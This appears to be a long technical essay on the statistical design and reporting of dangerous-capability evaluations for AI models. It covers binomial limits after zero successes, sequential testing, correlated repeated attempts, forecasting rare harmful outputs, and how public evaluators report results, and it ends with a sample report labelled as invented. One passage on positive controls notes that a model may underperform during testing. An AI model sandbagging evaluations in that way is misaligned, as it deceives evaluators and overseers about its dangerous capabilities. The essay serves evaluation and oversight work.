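The tester first chooses a success rate, p₀, that would be dangerous. If the model's true success rate is at least p₀, the chance that it fails all *n* attempts is at most (1 − p₀)^n. If this bound is below 5%, the tester can conclude, by the exact one-sided binomial test, that the true rate is lower than p₀.

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the success rate. After *n* failures and no successes, the 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a formula that *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) derives from the exact test:

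| Failed attempts, with no successes | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

After 20 failures in 20 attempts, the model might still succeed about one time in seven, which is the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate. Ruling out a 1% success rate at the same confidence level takes 299 attempts without a success. For more than about 30 attempts with no successes, the limit is close to 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of attempts (the rule of three). One success in 20 attempts raises the limit to 21.6%, and a tester who sees one success needs 473 attempts in total to rule out a 1% rate.

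The right value of p₀ depends partly on how often an attacker can try. Suppose an attacker can make 100 independent attempts, and the developer wants the chance of even one success to be below 5%. The success rate per attempt must then be below about 0.05%, which takes 5,841 failures to establish. At these error rates, the tester always needs about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker. Few developers could run that many attempts on long tasks. At 100 million tokens per attempt, the budget for the simulated networks described earlier, even 299 attempts would use about 30 billion tokens. If a failed attack would alert the victim, though, the attacker may get only one try, and a higher p₀ may be appropriate.

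A model can also be below the threshold and still fail to pass the test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, derive power curves, which give the chance of a negative finding at each true success rate. The table compares two plans for ruling out a rate of 1%:

| True success rate | Chance of no successes in 299 attempts | Chance of at most one success in 473 attempts |
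|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |

Both plans wrongly clear a model at the threshold about 5% of the time, but the shorter plan fails to clear a quarter of models whose true rate is a tenth of the threshold.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results rest on too few attempts to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. For example, a developer might report that a model failed all 50 attempts and treat its success rate as below 1%. A model with a 1% success rate would fail all 50 attempts 61% of the time, so the result is weak evidence for the claim.

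*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes a similar calculation for eight public safety benchmarks. If a model gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of prompts, it has a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench's 520 prompts. On the largest benchmark, with 2,100 items, the chance is still 12%. The same arithmetic applies to capability tests.

### Stopping early

A tester who has planned 473 attempts may not need to run them all. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, updates a running total after every attempt:

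L = s × ln(p₁/p₀) + f × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

Here *s* and *f* are the numbers of successes and failures so far, p₀ is the dangerous success rate, and p₁ is a lower rate that the developer considers harmless. The tester stops and declares the capability absent when *L* reaches ln((1 − β)/α), and stops without clearing the model when *L* falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). The parameter α is roughly the chance of wrongly clearing a model whose success rate is p₀, and β is roughly the chance of failing to clear one whose rate is p₁.

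With p₀ = 1%, p₁ = 0.1%, α = 5% and β = 10%, the two limits are 2.89 and −2.25. Each failure adds about 0.009 to the total, and each success subtracts 2.3. So the tester can stop after 320 consecutive failures, but one success cancels out about 254 failures. If the model can never do the task, the test ends after 320 attempts, 32% fewer than the fixed plan of 473. If the true rate is 0.1%, the test takes about 390 attempts on average, 17% fewer. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is truly absent.

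Testers have to set their stopping rules before testing starts. Suppose a tester plans to clear a model if it fails all 299 attempts, but sees one success and extends the test to 473 attempts, allowing that one success. Either plan alone would clear a model with a 1% success rate 5% of the time, but switching between them this way raises that to 7.6%.

Testing several capabilities, like testing many groups, raises the chance of at least one error. If a model is exactly at the threshold for five capabilities, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of capabilities, so each is tested at the 1% level, and ruling out a 1% success rate takes 459 failures per capability instead of 299. The Simes correction sorts the p-values and compares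 the smallest with 1%, the next with 2%, and so on up to 5%. By itself it tests only whether all five capabilities could be present, but procedures based on it can support claims about each one.

A developer who releases a model only if it passes all five tests doesn't need a correction for multiple tests to limit the chance of a wrong release. A model with a capability at the threshold passes that test 5% of the time, so it passes all five at most 5% of the time. But harmless models also fail more often under this rule. If each test clears a harmless model 92% of the time and the results are independent, only 66% of harmless models pass all five.

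### Repeated attempts at the same tasks

The calculations so far assume that attempts are independent, like draws from a large pool of different tasks. But testers usually run the same few tasks many times, and attempts at the same task tend to end the same way.

Suppose a model fails 30 attempts at each of ten tasks. If all 300 failures were independent, the upper limit on its success rate would be 1%. But if the model either always solves a task or never does, the last 29 attempts at each task add no information. The tester then has only ten independent results, and the model might be able to solve up to 26% of similar tasks.

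Most real cases are between these extremes. Statisticians measure the similarity of attempts at the same task with the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. The variance of the average grows by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of attempts per task. Kaur gives the example of 25 attempts per task and a correlation of 0.1, which makes the design effect 3.4, so the attempts are worth only about 29% of their number.

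Kaur warns against using this reduced number in the exact test, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no successes. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from task to task, is more suitable. With a correlation of 0.1 and an average success rate of 1%, an AI model would fail all 30 attempts at all ten tasks about 26% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would take about 22 tasks, or 660 attempts. Trying 300 different tasks once each would also reduce it to 5%, with fewer than half the attempts, though writing that many tasks may cost more than running them.

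Published results of zero successes often come from repeated attempts at a task. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines several such results from developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks and gave its model 30 attempts at each, while Google gave Gemini between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the challenge's complexity. The paper concludes that these counts can't be treated as numbers of independent trials.

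Results on even a large number of independent tasks support a claim only about tasks of the same kind. As Kaur points out, a model could fail every test task and still succeed at nearly everything attackers want, if the two have little in common. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when results on a subset of a family of tasks can guarantee anything about the whole family. They find that when tasks come from several environments, the number of tests needed depends on a statistical distance between those environments.

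### Forecasting rare successes

Testers can't make enough attempts to see very rare events. A model that answers millions of requests a day may give dangerous instructions once in a million requests, and a test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly miss this. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses extreme-value statistics, which describe the largest values in a sample, to forecast such events from small tests.

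The method uses each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. Two requests may both get a refusal, even though one would produce dangerous instructions once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in a billion. The researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extending this line gives a forecast for rarer and riskier requests.

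This means the exponent of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. If that probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast is then about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, for 10,000 requests and about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%, for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time. The average error on a base-10 logarithmic scale was 1.7 (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the requests. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared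 with 72% for the simpler method.

These figures imply that some forecasts were very poor. If 72% of the errors were no larger than 1 on the logarithmic scale and the average was 1.7, the remaining 28% must have averaged at least 3.5, which is a factor of about 3,000. A developer could use such forecasts as a warning, but a low forecast is weak evidence that the risk is small.

The method assumes that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, which isn't true when attackers study a model's refusals and change their approach. The researchers also mostly measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which they could calculate without sampling many answers. In a smaller test, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

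Long hacking tasks are harder to score because no single phrase shows that an attack has worked. Testers would have to estimate each probability from repeated attempts, and if every attempt fails, the estimate is zero and the score is undefined. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 answers per request in their smaller test, and raised this to 500 when fewer than ten requests had produced a success. This would be very expensive for tasks that use millions of tokens per attempt.

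### Why a score is a lower bound

An upper limit from the exact test applies only to the conditions under which the model was evaluated. Someone with better agent software, more computing power or more time might get better results from the same model, so a score is a lower bound on the model's ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists the inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities as a fundamental limitation of evaluations.

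Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how far such a lower bound can fall behind. They put danger on a single scale and assume that tests never give false alarms. The estimated danger is then the highest level that any test has detected. If the true level is *y*, the chance that the estimate is no higher than *x* is

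P(estimate ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrating from x to y

where r(u) is the sensitivity of testing at level *u*. It is high where testers have many good tests and low where they have few.

One of their examples uses a danger scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5. With a constant sensitivity of 0.5, testers underestimate danger by about 2 units on average once the AI system is fairly capable. When the system reaches 10, there is an 8% chance that they still haven't noticed it crossed the threshold. If danger rises by one unit per period, they notice the crossing 1.5 periods late on average. Quadrupling the sensitivity cuts this delay to half a period.

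Suppose testers have few hard tests, so that sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6. The average error grows from 1.9 units at level 6 to 4.6 at level 10, and the chance of missing the crossing rises to about 40%. The average delay among detected crossings falls slightly, to 1.27 periods, because many crossings that would have been detected late are now missed entirely. A developer who looked only at the delay would think testing had improved. If the threshold is above the level where testing becomes sparse, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80%.

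If all the effort goes to tests above the threshold, the estimate stays far too low until the AI system is already dangerous, which leaves little time to prepare. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend tests both near the estimated frontier and well above it. Their numbers are illustrative, and they acknowledge that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to measure. Their estimate also ignores partial progress, so the real error may be smaller if testers can extrapolate from it.

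*Safety Cases* (2024) argues that developers who rely on a model's inability must show a large margin of safety, because later improvements can raise the model's ability. Failing a task that is much easier than a real attack is therefore stronger evidence of inability than failing the attack itself. AISI similarly says that confidence in an argument from inability should decrease as results approach the threshold.

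Testers can address part of this problem with a positive control, which is a model known to have the capability. Suppose a reference model succeeds in 60% of attempts with the tester's prompts and software. A new model with the same ability would fail four times in a row only 2.6% of the time, so four failures are good evidence that the new model is weaker on that task. If the reference model succeeds only 5% of the time, the tester needs 59 failures for similar confidence, and should probably improve the software first. Neither result shows that the new model's success rate is below 1%. A model may also underperform during testing, and then even a long run of failures is weak evidence that the capability is absent.

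### Choosing the cut-off

At a given threshold, a tester can wrongly clear a model that has the capability or raise a false alarm about one that doesn't. With a fixed number of attempts, making one error less likely makes the other more likely.

Suppose a dangerous model succeeds in 1% of attempts, a harmless one succeeds in 0.2%, and the tester makes 500 independent attempts. The developer imposes safeguards if the number of successes reaches a chosen cut-off:

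| Safeguards required from | Dangerous model missed | False alarm for harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2 successes | 4.0% | 26% |
| 3 successes | 12% | 8.0% |
| 4 successes | 26% | 1.9% |
| 5 successes | 44% | 0.4% |

The best cut-off depends on the costs of the two errors and on how likely the model was to be dangerous before the test. Kaur gives the rule in terms of odds. The developer should release the model without the safeguards only if

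prior odds of danger × likelihood ratio ≤ 1/cost ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is harmless. The cost ratio is how many times worse a missed capability is than a false alarm.

If the prior odds are even and a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer can release a model without safeguards only if the likelihood ratio is at most 1/19, or 0.053. The ratio is 0.018 with no successes and 0.090 with one, so a single success requires safeguards. Under this rule, 63% of harmless models will get them too. If the two errors were equally bad, the developer could omit safeguards for a model with up to two successes.

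Prior odds can change the decision just as much. If the developer thinks only one model in ten is dangerous, two successes become acceptable even with the 19-to-1 cost ratio. A developer under pressure to release could reach the same result by choosing optimistic odds after seeing the score, so developers should fix both the odds and the cut-off before testing. Low prior odds are hard to justify when earlier results suggest a model is close to the threshold.

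More attempts reduce both errors. With 1,000 attempts and a cut-off of five successes, the tester misses 2.9% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 5.2% of harmless ones. This is much better than any row in the table, but it depends on the two groups having very different success rates. Closer rates take many more attempts to separate. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two models with success rates of 1% and 0.5%.

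Under the rule, a clean result can also be weak evidence about rare events. In a comparison of rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 attempts without a success multiply the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77, while one success multiplies them by 1.54. Kaur also reports that, for rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries more evidence than one harmful answer. Both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers on average.

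If no harmless model could complete a task, one confirmed success shows that the model can do it, however many other attempts failed. The tester still has to rule out a grading error. If a grader wrongly credits one attempt in 500, a model without the capability will average one recorded success in 500 attempts, which is enough to require safeguards under the strictest cut-off.

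## How are these checks reported?

Developers who check an evaluation must also decide how much to publish. Readers can't tell from a score alone whether the test separates the strongest models or what level of ability the score represents. TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, requires researchers to report both discrimination and calibration. Standards for AI evaluations cover parts of both, usually under other names.

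### What the standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Several criteria in its checklist are relevant to discrimination and calibration, although the checklist uses neither term.

The most useful criterion for discrimination is that developers report a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. With those figures for two models, a reader can judge whether the gap between the models' scores is larger than noise. Developers must also describe a human baseline, or explain why none is appropriate and offer another comparison.

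The STREAM criterion closest to a calibration check is that developers state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. A developer might write, for example, that a score below the experts' average rules the capability out. The checklist requires only that the developer state this interpretation of the score. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation or of the conclusions about risk.

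Another criterion, that developers include predictions of how models will perform in the near future, could become a calibration check over time. If a developer gave a 90% interval for its next model's score at each of ten releases, about nine of the ten scores should fall inside their intervals. If only five did, readers would know that the developer was overconfident.

Guidance on choosing benchmarks focuses more on discrimination. The Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks with low saturation, which still separate models as they improve, whatever the absolute scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, gives outside evaluators similar advice in *Best Practice* (2026). It advises evaluators of frontier models to look especially closely at saturation, and to check that a benchmark is neither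 too easy nor too hard for its purpose. But the document's scope excludes how to interpret results, and calibration is mostly a question of interpretation.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from ISED, Canada's innovation department, applies the same idea to published results. It recommends explaining how close a model's score is to other models' scores and giving confidence intervals for almost every evaluation. In its example, a model that solves 83 of 100 questions has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a model that solves 87 may be no better.

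The post treats overlapping intervals as a sign that there may be no real difference. This works for 100 questions but can mislead on larger benchmarks. If the two models had solved 830 and 870 of 1,000 questions, their intervals would overlap slightly (80.7% to 85.3% and 84.9% to 89.1%), but the difference would be significant, with a p-value of about 0.01. Reports that compare two models should therefore give an interval for the difference between their scores.

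NIST has drafted more general guidance, NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released the first public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The international network's July document still cites that draft.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's relevant practices. Practice 3.1, on statistical analysis, distinguishes variation between a model's answers to the same question from variation between sets of questions, a distinction NIST AI 800-3 covers in more detail. It also includes a warning that the analysis may not account for the prompt format or test conditions. Practice 3.2 suggests that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Practice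 3.3 is for evaluators to qualify their claims.

The Princeton University researchers want evaluators to also publish how much the results on each task vary between runs. Two models can both succeed 70% of the time, one by always failing the same tasks and the other by failing different tasks on each run. A developer can investigate a fixed set of failures, but unpredictable failures are weaker evidence that an ability is missing. The researchers also recommend measuring the calibration and discrimination of an agent's confidence in itself, rather than of the benchmark's scores.

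In Europe, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers evaluations in Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science summarises the appendix as requiring evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results under test conditions carry over to real conditions, so it includes the broad kind of calibration that laboratory trials try to establish. But a developer could argue for external validity by describing how realistic its tasks are, without comparing predicted and observed success rates.

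None of this guidance is as direct as the medical rule. One reason is that a clinical prediction model gives each patient a probability, which researchers can compare with what happens to the patient. An AI benchmark usually gives only the percentage of tasks solved, which researchers have to turn into a prediction before they can check calibration.

*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST's draft guidance for studies that measure how much AI helps people, opened for comment on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February.

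### What evaluators publish

METR, CAISI and the UK's AISI have published results on frontier models in enough detail to compare their reporting. The table covers METR's time horizons, AISI's narrow cyber suite and simulated networks, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which evaluates a Chinese open-weight model released in June.

| Evaluator | Intervals | Item-level data | Headroom at the top | Results by subgroup | Held-out validation | When a test is saturated |
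|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 95% intervals from resampling tasks | Enough for outsiders to refit the curves | Number of tasks of 8 hours or more | With and without public tasks | Predictions for left-out task families | Gives a lower limit and warns about values above 16 hours |
| CAISI | Standard errors for scores, 95% intervals for ability | None | Benchmark scores only | Four domains, with a separate cyber scale | None | No comment on mathematics scores of 95% or more |
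| UK AISI | Error bars on time horizons | Results on the six longest tasks | Number of tasks of 8 hours or more | Expert-level tasks | Trend refitted without each model | Points out the wide error bars and turns to harder tests |

Of the three, only METR has published a direct test of its predictions. AISI leaves out one model at a time, which tests the trend but not predictions for new tasks. METR and AISI both say plainly when their tests can no longer measure the strongest models.

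CAISI gives good reasons for several of its choices. It discloses that it switched off system-level safeguards for the closed models, states the token budgets, and marks the one score that it estimated from a subset of tasks. It also fits cyber ability separately from overall ability. GLM-5.2 is similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability, but its cyber ability is closer to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. A developer who used the overall scale to choose cyber safeguards would have underestimated the model's cyber ability by about two months.

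CAISI again gives no task difficulties or figures to support its claim that the Rasch model predicts well, so readers can't check the predictions.

The mathematics results show why a report should comment on saturation. All five models in CAISI's summary table score between 95% and 100% on all three mathematics benchmarks. Mythos Preview leads by a wide margin on a test of building software exploits, but has the lowest score on one of the mathematics benchmarks, at 95.0% ± 3.5. CAISI also found that mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt supplied by Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, so the choice of prompt made at least as much difference as the choice of model.

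GPT-5.5 solved all 30 problems in one of these tests, and CAISI reports the score as 100.0% ± 0.0. The usual standard error formula gives zero when there are no failures, even though the true success rate is still uncertain. If each problem counts once, the exact test gives a 95% lower limit of about 90% for the success rate on similar problems. Evaluators should report that limit instead of a standard error of zero.

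Reports from AI developers have been less consistent. McCaslin and colleagues found in 2025 that developers often left out basic details of how they ran the test and sometimes claimed above-human performance without saying which humans they meant. OpenAI's report on o3 used a version of ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, that the company had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. This makes the test more realistic, but baselines from the original version no longer apply.

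The reports of zero successes described in the previous section had a similar problem, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google counted attempts differently. Developers can avoid this by reporting both the number of tasks and the number of attempts per task.

### Why standard errors are not enough

A report can include an error bar for every score and still leave the most important comparison unresolved. CAISI used two current cyber benchmarks. In ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser into working attacks. They can earn up to 16 flags per flaw, from causing a crash to running code of their choice. CTF-Archive is the set of 285 hacking challenges from the DeepSeek evaluation. The scores, with standard errors, are:

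| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 65.6% ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 70.5% ± 2.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% ± 1.1 | 48.4% ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% ± 0.9 | 39.3% ± 2.9 |

The two benchmarks rank the strongest models in opposite orders. A single cyber rating would hide this, so the separate scores are more useful for judging what each model might do.

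The ExploitBench errors look too small. About 2,000 independent results would give an error of 1.1 points, and three attempts at each of the 41 flaws would produce about that many if all 16 flags were counted separately. But the flags mark stages of the same attack, so, like the steps on AISI's simulated networks, they are not independent. CAISI doesn't explain how it calculated the errors.

If a model's average share of flags varied from flaw to flaw with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error for similar flaws outside the benchmark would be 30/√41, or 4.7 points, more than four times the published figure. Mythos Preview would probably still be ahead of GPT-5.5, but there would no longer be evidence for a smaller lead.

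On CTF-Archive, the percentages correspond to 201 solved challenges for GPT-5.5 and 187 for Mythos Preview. If the two results were independent, the 4.9-point gap would have a standard error of about 3.9 points and would not be significant. However, both models attempted the same challenges, so a better test uses only the challenges that one model solved and the other did not. Two of the many patterns that fit the published scores are:

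| Solved only by GPT-5.5 | Solved only by Mythos Preview | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10 | 14 | about 0.02 |
| 64 | 50 | 14 | about 0.2 |

The benchmark separates the two models reasonably well in the top row, but the gap in the bottom row could easily be luck. The published scores are the same in both rows, so only someone with the result for each challenge can tell which row is closer to the truth.

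### Publishing results without publishing questions

Evaluators have good reasons not to publish everything. A biology benchmark may contain detailed answers that would help someone make a weapon, and a transcript of a successful cyber attack could serve as instructions. Public questions can also end up in training data. ISED recommends withholding dangerous material and describing how the evaluator built and validated the dataset, perhaps with made-up examples.

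But the results for each task are much less sensitive than the tasks themselves. An evaluator can publish a table with coded task names and a 1 or 0 in each cell. A table for 35 models and 285 tasks would have fewer than 10,000 cells. With this table and a list of tiers, outsiders could calculate AUCs, find tasks that stronger models fail more often, fit their own statistical models and test predictions on missing cells. They could also run the paired comparison above.

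CTF-Archive is public, so publishing results for each challenge would not reveal any questions. It would show which kinds of attack each model can carry out, and that may occasionally be a reason for caution. For a private suite, the evaluator could group results under broad labels such as "web exploitation" and combine categories that contain only one or two tasks.

A coded table can show that an item is suspicious but not what is wrong with it. The Princeton researchers found that wrong answer keys are especially harmful when measuring calibration. After they removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, nearly all agents predicted their own success more accurately. The agents had looked overconfident partly because the benchmark had marked their correct answers as wrong. A faulty key could distort an evaluation's own predictions in the same way, and someone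 has to read the task to find it.

If even coded results are too sensitive, an evaluator can publish summary statistics. A short table could give the predicted and observed success rate in each tier, the standard error at the strongest model's ability, and the number of tasks whose difficulty exceeds that ability. This reveals almost nothing about individual tasks. But readers can't try different tiers or another statistical model, so they have to trust the evaluator's choices.

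An independent organisation can check those choices in private. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers who omit sensitive details from a report share them with a body such as an AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. ISED similarly distinguishes between what evaluators tell the public, trusted bodies and the model's developer. The statement would be most useful if the outside body recalculated the results from the item-level data. If the body only confirmed that the developer's description was accurate, it could miss a standard error that is four times too small.

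Governments are making some of the necessary arrangements. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models, and can test models in classified settings. In March, CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

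NIST has also started a programme in which outsiders submit private datasets and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests and reports the results to both. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, the programme starts with models that process images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The same arrangement would let an evaluator check a secret benchmark on many companies' models without showing the companies the questions, although these first tests do not measure dangerous capabilities.

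The data for DualChem, a recent chemistry benchmark, are private, but summary results are public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem as a set of 600 questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which Scale AI developed with CAISI (by then renamed CAISSI). Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were typically about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%.

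These figures suggest that the benchmark is not saturated. With 600 questions, the standard error at 67% is about 1.9 points, so if the results were independent, the gap between two leading models would need to exceed 5 points to be significant. The figures don't show whether the leaders are that far apart, or whether the third of questions that the best models get wrong all have sound answer keys.

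Another compromise is to publish part of a benchmark and hold back the rest to check for contamination. ISED argues that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion, because developers can use the public part to generate similar training questions.

A larger private part also makes contamination easier to detect. Suppose an evaluator splits 285 tasks at random and a model solves about half of them. If a fifth of the tasks are private, the model's public and private scores must differ by about 21 percentage points for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If half are private, they must differ by about 17 points. Even with an equal split, the evaluator would therefore miss moderate contamination in a single model. Combining results from several models by the same developer might reveal a smaller effect, although contamination may affect each model differently.

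### A shared format for results

Published results are hard to combine even when nothing is secret. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, found 31 formats among results for more than 22,000 models and 2,273 benchmarks. In one of their examples, LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7% and 48.8% on the same knowledge test because different software ran it. An analyst who put both scores in one table could mistake the effect of the software for a difference in ability.

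Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public database for recording such details. Each entry describes who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and how to read the score, and has fields for standard errors and confidence intervals. A separate file can hold the prompt, answer and result for each question. If two evaluators get different scores for the same model, the database keeps both, along with the available details.

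The format could make many of these checks almost automatic. For example, an analyst could fit a Rasch model to results from several laboratories without first converting files for weeks. Batzner and colleagues provide software that converts the output of three common testing tools, including Inspect, which CAISI used for its GLM-5.2 evaluation. Technical difficulty is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to publishing CAISI's item-level results.

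However, most of the details are optional, including the file with individual results. The database accepts incomplete records so that it can include older results. This makes it much larger, but most checks of discrimination or calibration require complete entries. If evaluators publish complete results mainly for easy or harmless benchmarks, the database will be least useful for the tests that safety decisions depend on.

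For a hazardous benchmark, evaluators could use the same format but replace task names with codes and leave out the prompts and answers. They would still need to agree on the tiers, because if each laboratory chose its own, one laboratory's top tier might include models that another placed in the middle, and their AUCs would not be comparable.

### An invented sample report

The suite, models and results below are all invented. The report includes the main checks without revealing any tasks.

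*Harbour Cyber Suite (invented): discrimination and calibration*

Testers ran 24 AI models on 240 tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 5 million tokens per attempt. They sorted the models into three tiers using five benchmarks that contain no security tasks.

Middle-tier models outscored low-tier models in 91 of 96 pairs, an AUC of 0.95. Top-tier models outscored middle-tier models in 29 of 32 pairs, an AUC of 0.91.

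To check calibration, the testers used each model's results on the 180 shorter tasks to predict its success rate on the 60 longest. They estimated the difficulty of those 60 tasks from the other models' results and calculated the intervals by resampling groups of related tasks.

| Tier | Models | Predicted | Observed | Gap, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 6% | 5% | −1 | −3 to +1 |
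| Middle | 8 | 22% | 23% | +1 | −5 to +7 |
| Top | 4 | 48% | 61% | +13 | +4 to +22 |
| All models | 24 | 18% | 20% | +2 | −2 to +6 |

The strongest model's ability estimate has a standard error of 0.25 on the Rasch scale, compared with 0.17 for a typical middle-tier model. The two strongest models differ by 0.3, with a standard error of 0.35, so the suite does not separate them. Seventeen tasks have difficulties above the strongest model's ability estimate, and the designers have a working solution for each.

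Developers can use the suite to compare a new model with models in the low and middle capability tiers. They should not use it to show that a top-tier model is below a danger threshold, because top-tier models did better on long tasks than their results on shorter tasks implied. The suite's targets have no active defenders, and attackers may have larger token budgets than the testers did. The testers have published the result of every attempt, with codes in place of task names. A government institute holds the tasks and has repeated the calculations.
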